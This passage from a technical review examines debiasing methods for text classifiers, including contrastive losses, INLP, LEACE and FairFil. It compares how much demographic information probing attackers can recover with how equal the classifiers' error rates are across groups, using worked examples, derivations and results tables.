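The link between gender and profession weakens most between two and four professions, which is also where the demographic-parity version lost most of its fairness advantage. The weaker link could explain part of that loss, but it can't easily explain the decline from six professions to eight, because the link hardly changed there. A cleaner test would keep the same biographies throughout and merge their professions into fewer classes.

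### Mixing within classes did not equalise the errors

The per-class version should in principle suit the TPR gap better, because the gap compares people with the same true label. But on tweets it did worse than the demographic-parity version on every measure. Its fairness was 84.1, with a standard deviation of 3.0, and an attacker recovered the dialect 80.1 per cent of the time. On biographies its fairness was 85.2, about the same as without debiasing.

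This result is little evidence for or against mixing groups within classes, because the loss did not mix them. Leakage was 80 per cent on a test set where mood does not predict dialect, so the dialects remained largely separate within each mood. This may be because the loss pulls only weakly on distant examples at low temperatures.

Some of the paper's results contradict its claim that the demographic-parity version "consistently outperforms" the per-class version. The per-class version had the better balance of accuracy and fairness with four, six and eight professions, and it was slightly closer to the ideal point on the full set of biographies.

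### Linear and non-linear attackers

Before choosing an attacker, Shen and colleagues tried nine designs on the untreated classifier's vectors. The linear attacker correctly identified the dialect of 84.8 per cent of tweets and the gender in 96.6 per cent of biographies. The other eight, all neural networks, did better, scoring 87.0 to 87.9 per cent on tweets and 97.8 to 98.0 per cent on biographies. Larger networks had no clear advantage over smaller ones.

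These differences are small because a linear attacker already finds most of the signal in untreated vectors. The choice of attacker can matter far more on vectors that a debiasing method has changed. INLP removes only linear traces, and its leakage on tweets rose from 68.2 per cent with the linear attacker of 2021 to 86.7 per cent with the neural attacker of 2022. The change in settings probably can't explain this increase, because INLP's gap in error rates more than halved, which suggests that it changed the vectors more than before.

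The contrastive loss had no such increase on tweets, probably because its task term packs each mood tightly.

Small differences between the two papers' results mean little. The linear attacker in the 2021 paper recovered gender from the untreated biographies 99.2 per cent of the time, more than any of the neural networks did in 2022, but it worked on vectors from a separately trained encoder.

### What the task label gives away

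Part of the gap between 76.3 per cent leakage on biographies and 54.2 per cent on tweets comes from the tasks. On the biographies, guessing gender from a person's true profession is right 62.7 per cent of the time. As with the 2021 results, we can subtract this figure from each method's leakage to estimate how much avoidable information the method left.

| Method | Leakage on biographies | Points above 62.7 | Avoidable leakage removed |
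|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 98.0% | 35.3 | – |
| Three adversaries | 88.6% | 25.9 | 27% |
| Contrastive, per class | 84.9% | 22.2 | 37% |
| Contrastive | 76.3% | 13.6 | 61% |

The 62.7 per cent is not a strict minimum for these classifiers, which get about 18 per cent of professions wrong. A vector can leak less if it blurs together professions with different proportions of men and women.

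Guessing a tweet's dialect from its mood is right 80 per cent of the time in the skewed training data but only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance, in the balanced test data. The 4.2 points above chance in the 54.2 per cent result must therefore come from other traces of dialect.

However, the true leakage may be higher. The paper's appendix suggests that the attackers learned from the ordinary, skewed training tweets. Suppose that a vector reveals the mood perfectly and also contains a clue to the dialect that is right 70 per cent of the time. Among the training tweets, a happy tweet is four times as likely to be in AAE as in SAE. Even if the clue points to SAE, the odds still favour AAE by

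$$4 \times \frac{0.3}{0.7} \approx 1.7 \text{ to } 1.$$

An attacker therefore does best on the training tweets by ignoring the clue and predicting from mood. It then scores 50 per cent on the balanced test tweets, whereas an attacker trained on balanced tweets would use the clue and score 70 per cent.

The effect is smaller when mood is harder to read from the vector. If mood can be read correctly 76 per cent of the time, about the accuracy of the contrastive classifier, it favours one dialect by only 1.9 to 1. The attacker then ignores a single clue only if that clue is right less than about 66 per cent of the time. With a leakage of 54 per cent, the vector may still contain a modest dialect signal that a differently trained attacker would find.

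### Why low leakage and equal errors are separate goals

A small invented example shows how the two can diverge. A classifier has to distinguish surgeons from nurses, with 50 men and 50 women in each profession. We compare two encoders.

The first produces a vector of two numbers, one for the profession and one for the gender, both without error. The final layer uses the profession number and gives the gender number a weight of zero. An attacker can read the gender directly from the vector, but the classifier makes no mistakes for either group.

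The second encoder produces a single number, which is positive if the biography looks like a surgeon's. Its sign is right for 45 of the 50 men in each profession but only 35 of the 50 women, perhaps because the training data contained fewer biographies like theirs. The number is therefore positive for 50 men (45 surgeons and 5 nurses) and 50 women (35 surgeons and 15 nurses), so it doesn't help predict gender.

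| Encoder | Correct for men | Correct for women | Leakage | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession and gender | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Uneven clue to profession | 90% | 70% | 50% | 20 points |

Like the first encoder, Gate produces vectors that contain the attribute but makes fairly equal errors. The second encoder's mistakes about women go in both directions and cancel out when everyone is counted together. An attacker that knew a person's true profession could guess their gender correctly 60 per cent of the time.

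On the tweets, we can go a step further and calculate how much leakage a gap in error rates requires. Suppose that the classifier calls a share $p_{\mathrm{AAE}}$ of the AAE tweets happy and a share $p_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ of the SAE tweets. An attacker who sees only the predicted mood, and guesses AAE whenever it is "happy", is right in this fraction of a balanced test set:

$$\frac{p_{\mathrm{AAE}} + (1 - p_{\mathrm{SAE}})}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{p_{\mathrm{AAE}} - p_{\mathrm{SAE}}}{2}.$$

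The skewed training data tend to make the classifier label AAE tweets happy too often and SAE tweets sad too often. If its errors on the two dialects differ only in this way, and by the same amount for happy and sad tweets, then $p_{\mathrm{AAE}} - p_{\mathrm{SAE}}$ equals the TPR gap, and the attacker's advantage over chance is half that gap.

The rule fits the 2021 results well. It uses the gaps reported then to predict leakage from the output of 70.1 per cent for the untreated classifier (measured: 71.0), 68.4 for INLP (67.8), 65.3 for the adversaries (65.0) and 57.0 for the contrastive loss (55.3).

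So even a little leakage can produce a large gap. The contrastive classifier's gap of 11.9 points in 2022 corresponds to an attacker who is right 56 per cent of the time, close to the measured 54.2. The adversaries' gap of 9.6 points requires leakage of only about 55 per cent, but an attacker recovered the dialect 78.8 per cent of the time. Most of the dialect signal in their vectors evidently did not affect the difference in error rates.

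### Two correlations, and a more direct test

Shen and colleagues calculated how strongly representational and empirical fairness correlate across methods. They sorted the eight methods into five groups: the untreated classifier, INLP with the adversaries, FairBatch with EO-GLB, Gate, and the two contrastive versions. They fitted a two-dimensional normal distribution to each method's five runs and drew 20,000 random points from each group, so that every group counted equally. The Pearson correlation was 0.072 for the tweets and −0.222 for the biographies, where methods that hid gender better tended to have larger gaps.

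These two numbers can't support much. The 100,000 points come from only 40 training runs per dataset, and drawing more points adds no information about other methods. The result also depends heavily on which methods are in the comparison. We can approximate the calculation from the published averages and standard deviations:

| Methods included | Tweets | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| All five groups | 0.06 | −0.46 |
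| Without the untreated classifier | −0.25 | – |
| Without the contrastive versions | – | 0.2 |

The value for all the biography results has the same sign as the published one but is further from zero. Removing one group reverses the sign on either dataset. The paper's conclusion that there is "little to no linear dependency" therefore describes this particular set of methods, one of which reveals the attribute on purpose. The individual cases are better evidence. Gate alone shows that a method can make errors more equal without hiding the attribute.

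A more direct test is to change the strength of a single method and see whether fairness improves as leakage falls. Leteno and colleagues did this in 2025 with a penalty on the statistical dependence between the classifier's hidden vector and the hidden vector of a second network that predicts the attribute. When they raised the penalty's weight from 1 to 100 on biographies, leakage fell from 96.7 to 77.7 per cent, but fairness also fell slightly, from 89.0 to 87.9. On tweets, the same change lowered leakage from 86.9 to 83.0 per cent and raised fairness from 91.4 to 94.7, but accuracy fell by seven points. Lower leakage therefore came with more equal errors on tweets but not on biographies, where leakage fell much further.

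The separation also appears outside text. *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026), a study of chest X-rays, found that linear erasure narrowed an age-related gap in missed diagnoses even though a neural attacker could still partly recover age.

### Attackers on language-model vectors in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods can hide gender from non-linear attackers much better than the contrastive loss did. Simai and colleagues trained an encoder to produce vectors that are statistically independent of gender, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from the new one and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the new vector needs to keep only the other information. The method uses no profession labels. They then ran new classifiers on the biographies to predict gender and profession.

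| Language model | Gender recovered | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% |
| DeepSeek-7B | about 57% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | about 63% | about 81% |

The LLaMA result is very close to the 62.7 per cent that an attacker could score by knowing only each person's true profession. For the other three models, the attacker scored below that level, and profession accuracy was also lower.

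*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows how sharply profession accuracy falls as gender recovery nears chance. In its tests on the biographies, the method removes gender by projecting the vectors onto fewer dimensions. With 200 dimensions, gender recovery was 56.8 per cent and profession accuracy was 68.5 per cent. With 50 dimensions, gender recovery fell by about three points to 54.0 per cent, roughly what guessing "male" achieves, but profession accuracy fell by 14 points to 54.2 per cent.

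Some of this loss is unavoidable. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved that a representation's usefulness for its task trades off against how much it leaks beyond that task. Simai and colleagues warn that erasing an attribute does not guarantee fairness, because the attribute can be entangled with information the task needs.

With large language models, the result also depends on which vector the attacker gets. In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to summarise hospital records and used gradient reversal to remove the patient's recorded race from the vector of the last token in the prompt. The test data had equal numbers of patients in five racial categories, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. A linear attacker scored 20.3 per cent on the treated vector and a neural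 one scored 20.6. The neural attacker had scored only 23.6 per cent on the original model, so there was little to remove.

The average of all the prompt's token vectors still revealed much more, with attackers recovering race 27 to 33 per cent of the time, depending on the layer and the attacker. When Liu and colleagues trained the adversary on this average instead, a linear attacker still reached 30.8 per cent at the best point in training. The last token's protection was also fragile, as the neural attacker's accuracy rose from 20.6 to 22.8 per cent after 800 more training steps.

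## Mixing groups within each class: toxic comments and biographies

When a label is more common in one group than in another, a classifier whose predictions are independent of the group can't be perfectly accurate. Mixing the groups only among examples with the same label avoids this conflict. Shen and colleagues designed their per-class loss to do this, but in the 2022 retest it left the groups too far apart to show whether the idea works. Chi, Chang and colleagues (2022) derived a different contrastive loss for the same purpose in *Conditional Supervised Contrastive Learning for Fair Text Classification*. Their loss did better than adversarial debiasing on toxic comments and on biographies, though nobody tested how well it hid the attribute.

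### What full independence costs

The share of a group that has a label is the group's base rate. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved a limit for classifiers that choose between two labels. If the predictions satisfy demographic parity, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference between their base rates:

$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\geq\; |p_0 - p_1|.$$

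Here $\mathrm{Err}_a$ is the classifier's error rate on group $a$, and $p_a$ is the group's base rate. The proof is mostly a counting argument.

1. Suppose that a share $p$ of a group are surgeons and the classifier labels a share $q$ of the group as surgeons. It must get at least $|p - q|$ of the group wrong.
2. Demographic parity makes $q$ the same for both groups, so the error rates add up to at least $|p_0 - q| + |p_1 - q|$.
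3. That sum is smallest when $q$ lies between the two base rates, and there it equals $|p_0 - p_1|$.

In the invented example from the first section, 50 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women were surgeons. The classifier that selected 40 people from each group misclassified 10 per cent of the men and 20 per cent of the women. Those error rates add up to 30 percentage points, which equals the gap between the two groups' shares of surgeons, so no classifier with demographic parity could have had a lower total.

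The base rates are much further apart in Moji's training tweets, where 80 per cent of the AAE tweets are happy but only 20 per cent of the SAE tweets are. A sentiment classifier with demographic parity would misclassify at least 30 per cent of those tweets. The balanced test tweets have equal base rates, so a classifier could satisfy demographic parity on them without making any errors.

Zhao and Gordon also covered encoders that hide the attribute only partly. If the groups are equally large and the best possible attacker is right a share $L$ of the time, their result becomes

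$$\mathrm{Err}_0 + \mathrm{Err}_1 \;\geq\; |p_0 - p_1| - (2L - 1).$$

For the surgeons, leakage below 65 per cent is therefore possible only with some mistakes. An attacker who knew only each person's true profession would also be right 65 per cent of the time.

To see the tradeoff in practice, Zhao and Gordon trained a network on US census records to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. In the data, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women did, a difference in base rates of 19.7 points. They then added an adversary that predicts gender and raised its weight.

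| Weight of the adversary | Error rates of men and women, added | Difference in the share predicted to earn $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 27.5 points | 18.9 points |
| 1 | 28.6 | 11.3 |
| 5 | 29.5 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 36.0 | 2.8 |

The errors grew as the predictions became more independent of gender, which agrees with the theorem. But the theorem explains little of the increase. With a difference of 3.2 points in the predictions, it requires an error of at least 16.5 points, and the network's error was already 27.5 points before debiasing. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 added 6.5 points of error but barely changed how much the predictions depended on gender, so the added error probably comes from the training method.

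### Independence among people with the same label

Zhao, Coston and colleagues proved in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) that a weaker condition avoids the limit. If the vectors of male and female surgeons have the same distribution, and so do the vectors of men and women who are not surgeons, any classifier that sees only the vectors will recognise equal shares of male and female surgeons. It will also misclassify equal shares of the other men and women, so it satisfies equalized odds.

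A perfect classifier is still possible under this condition, because the encoder could map all surgeons to one point and everyone else to another. The classifier may select more men than women, but Zhao and colleagues proved that the gap can't exceed the difference in base rates. To train such an encoder, they used a separate adversary for each label, trained to distinguish the groups using only examples with that label.

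A contrastive loss can also hold a variable fixed. *Conditional Contrastive Learning* (Tsai, Ma and colleagues, 2021) does this without task labels. In its speech experiment, the encoder was trained to identify which later passage of a recording belonged with a given earlier one. Normally the wrong answers come from many speakers, so recognising the voice helps. Tsai and colleagues took them all from the same speaker, which made the voice useless for the task.

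A classifier could then identify the speaker from the vectors 71.2 per cent of the time, down from 93.4 per cent with the ordinary loss. Accuracy at recognising speech sounds rose slightly, from 63.6 to 64.3 per cent. With 251 speakers, 71.2 per cent is still far above chance. The new loss made information about the voice less useful to the encoder but did not penalise the encoder for keeping it.

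Tsai and colleagues also tried the method on the census records, with gender as the fixed variable. The difference between men's and women's predictions was 0.06, compared with 0.23 for the ordinary contrastive loss. Both versions explicitly limited how much information about gender the vectors could contain. An earlier method without a contrastive loss reached 0.07, so these results don't show much advantage for contrastive learning itself.

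### From a fairness criterion to two losses

Chi and colleagues fixed both the task label and the sensitive attribute. Let $Z$ be the vector of a randomly chosen text, $A$ its sensitive attribute and $Y$ its task label. Their target is

$$I(Z; A \mid Y) = H(Z \mid Y) - H(Z \mid A, Y) = 0,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $I$ is mutual information. In words, for someone who already knows a text's label, the vector gives no further information about its group. The classifier computes its prediction from $Z$ alone, so reaching this target guarantees equalized odds.

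Contrastive losses compare pairs of vectors, whereas the target involves a vector and an attribute. To connect them, Chi and colleagues made an altered copy of each text, for example by replacing some words with synonyms or by translating the text into another language and back. Let $Z'$ be the vector of the copy. Their lemma states that

$$\Delta - \epsilon \;\leq\; I(Z; A \mid Y) \;\leq\; \Delta + \epsilon, \qquad \Delta = I(Z'; Z \mid Y) - I(Z'; Z \mid A, Y).$$

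The first term of $\Delta$ is the information that a copy gives about its original when we know the label. The second is the information it gives when we also know the group. The lemma assumes that $H(Z \mid Z', Y) \leq \epsilon$ for some small $\epsilon$, so the copy's vector and the label nearly determine the original's vector.

The proof writes both terms of $\Delta$ as differences of entropies and rearranges them:

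$$\Delta = I(Z; A \mid Y) - \big[\,H(Z \mid Z', Y) - H(Z \mid Z', A, Y)\,\big].$$

If entropies can't be negative, the bracket lies between 0 and $\epsilon$, and the lemma follows. To make $I(Z; A \mid Y)$ small, training should therefore lower $I(Z'; Z \mid Y)$ and raise $I(Z'; Z \mid A, Y)$. Neither can be calculated exactly, so Chi and colleagues replaced each with a bound.

For the term to be lowered, they proved an upper bound,

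$$I(Z'; Z \mid Y) \;\leq\; -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z' \mid z, y)\big],$$

where $z$ and $z'$ come from two independently chosen texts with the same label. They then assumed that the probability $p(z' \mid z, y)$ is proportional to the exponentiated similarity of the two vectors. Under that assumption, making texts with the same label more similar lowers the bound. The supervised contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$ on the task labels does this, so they used it.

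For the term to be raised, they used a lower bound that works like a multiple-choice test. The encoder has to match a text to its own copy among texts with the same label and the same attribute. The better it does, the higher the bound. The corresponding loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}} = -\sum_i \frac{1}{|C_i|} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii'}}}{\sum_{k \in C_i} e^{s_{ik}}}.$$

- $i'$ is the copy of text $i$, and $s_{ii'}$ is the scaled similarity of their vectors.
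- $C_i$ is the set of all other vectors in the batch with the same label and attribute as $i$, including $i'$.

Chi and colleagues trained with these losses in two ways. The two-stage version first trains the encoder on $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$, then freezes it and trains a classifier with cross-entropy. The one-stage version trains the encoder and classifier together on $(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ce}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$. In both, $\lambda$ sets the weight of the fairness term.

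### How much the derivation proves

The assumption is strong. An attribute with two values has at most one bit of entropy, so $I(Z; A \mid Y)$ is at most one bit, and the lemma is informative only if $\epsilon$ is well below that. If a copy is equally likely to have come from either of two originals, the remaining uncertainty about the original is already one bit.

The proof also treats the vectors as discrete, which guarantees that their entropy isn't negative. The entropy of a continuous variable can be negative. For example, a number distributed uniformly over an interval of length 0.5 has an entropy of −1 bit. The step that confines the bracket between 0 and $\epsilon$ therefore fails for continuous vectors.

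This part is easy to repair. The chain rule for mutual information gives an exact equation that also holds for continuous vectors, as long as the terms are finite:

$$I(Z; A \mid Y) = \Delta + I(Z; A \mid Z', Y).$$

The last term is the information about the attribute that the original's vector adds to the label and the copy's vector. It is small if the copy indicates the group almost as well as the original, which is a much milder requirement than being able to identify the original from the copy. The term is never negative, so $\Delta$ can understate the remaining information but can't overstate it. If altering a comment deletes the word that identified the group, $\Delta$ leaves out the information that word contributed.

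The upper bound has a more serious weakness. Its proof drops a term by assuming that the logarithm of a probability is never positive, which again holds only for discrete values. Even in the discrete case, the bound is loosest when the lemma's assumption holds best. Suppose a class has two equally likely vectors, and a copy identifies the right one 99 per cent of the time. The true information is 0.92 bits, but the bound is 3.3 bits. As the copies become perfectly reliable, the bound goes to infinity, because the probability that a copy of one text came from the other falls to zero.

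The supervised contrastive loss also differs slightly from this bound, because its denominator includes examples from other classes, while $p(z' \mid z, y)$ concerns a single class.

Matching a text to its copy among $n$ candidates can demonstrate at most $\log n$ of information, so the number of candidates limits the multiple-choice bound. Leteno and colleagues cite a related result that a reliable lower bound needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the mutual information. Some groups in the biographies are so small that even in the largest batches Chi and colleagues tried, which held 256 biographies, fewer than one on average would belong to a rapper. If a batch contains only one female rapper, her copy is the only candidate, so $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ is zero for her and has no effect.

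Subtracting a lower bound on one term from an upper bound on the other gives an upper bound on $\Delta$, so training that reduces this bound lowers the limit on the leak. The mutual-information argument for the reversed sign in Shen and colleagues' loss gives no such bound. But an upper bound several bits above $\Delta$, which is at most one bit, guarantees nothing, so the derivation is better read as a motivation for the losses than as a proof that they work.

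### A batch of four comments

This example uses a batch of four comments and their altered copies. The anchor is a harmless comment that mentions a Black identity. The temperature is 0.5, $\lambda$ is 1, and the original and altered versions of each of the other three comments are equally similar to the anchor. As before, positive numbers are pulls and negative numbers are pushes.

| Neighbour | Cosine | Task term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$ | Fairness term $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ | Sum |
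|---|---|---|---|---|
| The anchor's own copy | 0.95 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.16 |
| Harmless, Black identity (each version) | 0.8 | +0.02 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Harmless, other identity (each version) | 0.4 | +0.12 | 0 | +0.12 |
| Toxic, Black identity (each version) | 0.6 | −0.12 | 0 | −0.12 |

The task term pulls both harmless comments towards the anchor, and pulls the more distant one more strongly. The fairness term pushes away only the comment that shares the anchor's label and identity, because the encoder has to distinguish that comment from the anchor's copy. The net pull is towards the harmless comment about another identity, so the groups mix within the harmless class while the toxic comment moves away.

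The fairness term does not itself pull the groups together. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 would increase the push on the other comment about a Black identity from 0.08 to 0.48, but the pull across groups would stay at 0.12. A large $\lambda$ mostly scatters each group within its class, which could make the classes harder to separate without mixing the groups any further.

The two terms also work against each other. If every class collapsed to a single point, neither loss would be zero, although Chi and colleagues describe this as an ideal case in which both reach zero. The anchor's copy would be one of three equally similar candidates, so the fraction in $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ would be one third, and training on this term would spread the vectors out again.

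This loss avoids the cancellation that affects the original fair contrastive loss. The denominator of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cs}}$ contains only vectors with the anchor's label and attribute, so it can't cancel the denominator of $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{scl}}$, which covers the whole batch. The task term can therefore still spread all the classes apart.

### Toxic comments and biographies

The first dataset comes from Jigsaw, a Google company, and consists of comments from an online forum. People rated each comment for toxicity and marked which identities it mentioned. Chi and colleagues used the 42,906 comments that mention a race or ethnicity, of which 28 per cent are toxic. They divided these into comments that mention a Black identity (38 per cent) and comments that mention only other races or ethnicities.

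The sensitive attribute in the toxic comment data is what a comment is about, whereas in Moji it was a guess about who wrote the tweet. Equal error rates matter because a false positive can remove a harmless comment about Black people, and a false negative leaves an abusive one online. The second dataset was Bias in Bios, with 393,423 biographies and all 28 professions.

Chi and colleagues trained all of BERT, not just two layers on top of it. They compared their losses with plain cross-entropy, one adversary, three adversaries with the diversity penalty, and INLP. They adapted the other debiasing methods to work within each class, which makes the comparison fairer than one against methods designed for demographic parity. They ran each method with five random seeds.

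They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the model flags. They measured unfairness by adding up how far each group's true and false positive rates lie from the overall rates. With two groups, this equals the TPR gap plus the gap in false positive rates. For biographies, they added this measure up across all professions, so the totals can't be compared with the TPR gaps in the earlier trials.

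As $\lambda$ increased, the gaps shrank and the F1 score fell. Two-stage training generally gave better trade-offs than one-stage training. Two-stage training and INLP performed best overall. On biographies, they performed about equally well, but the two-stage results varied less between runs. The adversarial methods were less stable and did consistently worse, especially on biographies.

On toxic comments, two-stage training reached the highest F1 score of any method. At scores around 0.58, its gap was also smaller and more consistent than INLP's, but INLP did better between 0.62 and 0.64. The paper's introduction overstates this result by crediting the contrastive losses with the best trade-offs. Chi and colleagues published the comparison as charts, without exact figures.

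INLP's success depended heavily on its starting encoder. It worked well on the encoder from the training epoch with the best validation loss, but had almost no effect on the one from the last epoch. On BERT without training on the task, accuracy collapsed as the number of projection rounds grew. The contrastive loss was less sensitive to its settings. On biographies, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 shrank the gap for a wide range of temperatures, batch sizes and ways of altering the text.

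Two-stage training succeeded on biographies, unlike in the 2021 trials. In those trials, the pipelined version of the fair contrastive loss, which also trained the encoder without cross-entropy, got 43 per cent of the professions wrong. The denominator that remains in the loss may partly explain the difference, because it pushes all 28 professions apart. Training the whole of BERT probably helped too, but no experiment has separated the two explanations.

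Chi and colleagues did not train an attacker, so they did not measure leakage. They plotted the biographies' vectors in two dimensions. With cross-entropy or the task term alone, men and women formed small separate clusters within professions, and adding the fairness term made them look more mixed. But such plots can distort distances, and the 2022 retest showed that more equal errors are not evidence of lower leakage. It is therefore unknown whether the loss brought $I(Z; A \mid Y)$ close to zero.

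### Leakage overall and within classes

A test of that target would have to compare people with the same label, because an attacker can often guess the attribute from the label alone, as with the nurses and surgeons. An encoder can also seem to hide the attribute across the whole population while the groups remain distinguishable within each class.

With Moji's proportions, erasure itself can cause this. Suppose that happy tweets score 10 points higher than sad ones on some linear score, in both dialects. Because AAE tweets are more often happy, their average is 6 points above the SAE average. To make the averages equal, an eraser has to make AAE tweets score 6 points lower than SAE tweets of the same mood, so happy AAE tweets become harder to recognise as happy.

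He and colleagues measured this effect in 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was the presence of a chest tube, a sign that the patient has been treated. Of the images with a tube, 88 per cent showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. They compared LEACE, which equalises the two groups' overall means, with a new version that equalises the groups' means within each diagnosis.

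Each score below is the probability of ranking a random positive image above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For each leakage score, the attacker was either a linear model or a neural network, whichever did better in validation.

| Test | Original vectors | Overall erasure | Within-class erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
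| Finding the tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Finding a collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Finding a collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After overall erasure, the vectors passed two common checks. A linear attacker tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, and the stronger attacker scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker detected the tube with a score of 0.771. Overall erasure also reduced the linear classifier's performance far more, and it made treated collapsed lungs harder to detect than untreated ones.

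The two methods leaked almost equally within diagnoses, although overall erasure looks better in the first row. Neither method stopped non-linear attackers. Evidence is also limited for images with a tube but no collapsed lung, since each test set had only 34 of them.

Experiments on text show the same harm to the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, sampled biographies to vary how strongly being a professor was associated with gender. They also used toxic comments in English, German and French, with language as the attribute to remove. The stronger the association, the more of the linear task signal LEACE removed. A projection that preserves this signal while equalising the group means gave higher accuracy, both overall and for the combination of label and group where accuracy was lowest.

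That advantage has limits. Holstege and colleagues proved that the two projections lead to identical predictions if one retrains a linear classifier without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). A proof by He and colleagues shows that a projection must leave some linear trace of the attribute within classes if it keeps the task signal and equalises the overall means.

Within-class erasure helps more when the association is stronger. He and colleagues also tested it on 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of faces, most of them only weakly associated. The linear classifier's average improvement across all pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, within-class erasure avoided about two thirds of the loss that overall erasure caused in comparisons between people from different groups.

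## Making the pairs by swapping words: FairFil and a null result on legal documents

The contrastive losses of Shen and colleagues and of Chi and colleagues need a group label for every text. Another approach avoids these labels by swapping words in each text, such as "he" for "she", and using a loss that pulls the two versions together. *FairFil* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2021) introduced an early method of this kind. It weakened gender stereotypes in a test of word associations, but when other researchers tried a version of it on the biographies, error rates within professions stayed about as unequal as before. A 2026 study of court judgments also found no effect from a loss built on word pairs, although that loss pushed the paired words apart.

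### How FairFil works

FairFil, short for "fair filter", leaves the sentence encoder (here BERT) frozen and adds a small network on top.

1. A program looks up each gendered word of a sentence $x$ in a list and replaces it with its counterpart. This gives a copy $x'$.
2. The frozen encoder turns the two sentences into vectors $z$ and $z'$.
3. The filter, a single layer of artificial neurons, turns these into new vectors $d$ and $d'$. Later classifiers use $d$ instead of $z$.
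4. A contrastive term rewards the filter when a scoring network can match $d$ to $d'$ among the copies of all the sentences in the batch.
5. A second term penalises the filter for information about the gendered words that remains in $d$.

The contrastive term is an estimate of the mutual information between $d$ and $d'$:

$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{g(d_i,\,d'_i)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{g(d_i,\,d'_j)}}$$

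Here $g$ is the score that a two-layer network gives to a pair of vectors. The second term is

$$I_{\mathrm{CLUB}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log q(w_i \mid d_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log q(w_j \mid d_i)\right],$$

where $w_i$ is BERT's vector for a gendered word in sentence $i$, and $q$ is the probability density that another small network assigns to a word vector given $d_i$. Training minimises $-I_{\mathrm{NCE}} + \beta\, I_{\mathrm{CLUB}}$, where $\beta$ is a weight.

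The network that computes $q$ learns to predict the gendered word from the filtered vector, while the filter learns to make the vector useless for that prediction. This is close to adversarial debiasing and has the same weakness. If $q$ is a poor predictor, the second term can be low even when the vector still contains gender information.

Cheng and colleagues trained the filter on 183,060 sentences from five collections, including Wikipedia articles, film reviews and Reddit posts. The sentences did not need group labels or task labels.

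### One sentence pair

Cheng and colleagues give the example "He is good at playing his basketball", whose copy is "She is good at playing her basketball". Suppose the batch also contains the copies "Her father repaired the car" and "The girl wrote a poem". The scoring network compares the original basketball sentence with all three copies. The scores below are invented.

| Candidate copy | Score early in training | Share | Score later | Share |
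|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is good at playing her basketball | 1.0 | 41% | 3.0 | 88% |
| His mother repaired the car | 0.8 | 34% | 0.5 | 7% |
| The boy wrote a poem | 0.5 | 25% | 0.0 | 4% |

The sentence's contribution to $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ is the logarithm of three times the correct copy's share. It rises from 0.21 to 0.97 and cannot exceed $\log 3 \approx 1.10$.

For the second term, suppose that "he" and "she" are the only gendered words and equally common, and that $q$ gives "he" four times the density of "she" for this vector. The contribution is then $\tfrac{1}{2}\log 4 \approx 0.69$. It falls to zero when $q$ gives both words the same density.

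### Matching two versions does not make them alike

The contrastive term alone does not force the filter to remove gender. A swap always reverses the gender, so the scoring network can learn that the partner of a "he" sentence is a "she" sentence. If the filtered vectors contained only gender and half the sentences in the batch were about men, this rule would eliminate half the candidates, and $I_{\mathrm{NCE}}$ would be $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. If the vectors contained nothing, it would be zero. The term can therefore reward the filter for keeping gender, at least until the topic is enough to identify the partner. A loss based on cosine similarity would instead penalise any difference between the two vectors in a pair.

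Only the second term targets gender directly, but the contrastive term alone produced most of the improvement in the experiments. This may be because a small scoring network learns to recognise similar vectors more easily than opposite ones.

### Association tests and task accuracy

Cheng and colleagues measured bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It places words in bland templates such as "This is …" and checks whether, for example, male terms lie closer than female terms to words about careers rather than families. For each gendered sentence $t$, let $s(t)$ be its average cosine to the career sentences minus its average cosine to the family sentences. The effect size is

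$$\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{male}}\, s(t) - \mathrm{mean}_{\mathrm{female}}\, s(t)}{\mathrm{std}\; s(t)},$$

with the standard deviation taken over both groups. Zero means no difference in association. The table gives the average absolute effect size over six gender tests. In the last three rows, the researchers had fine-tuned BERT on a task with the trained filter in place.

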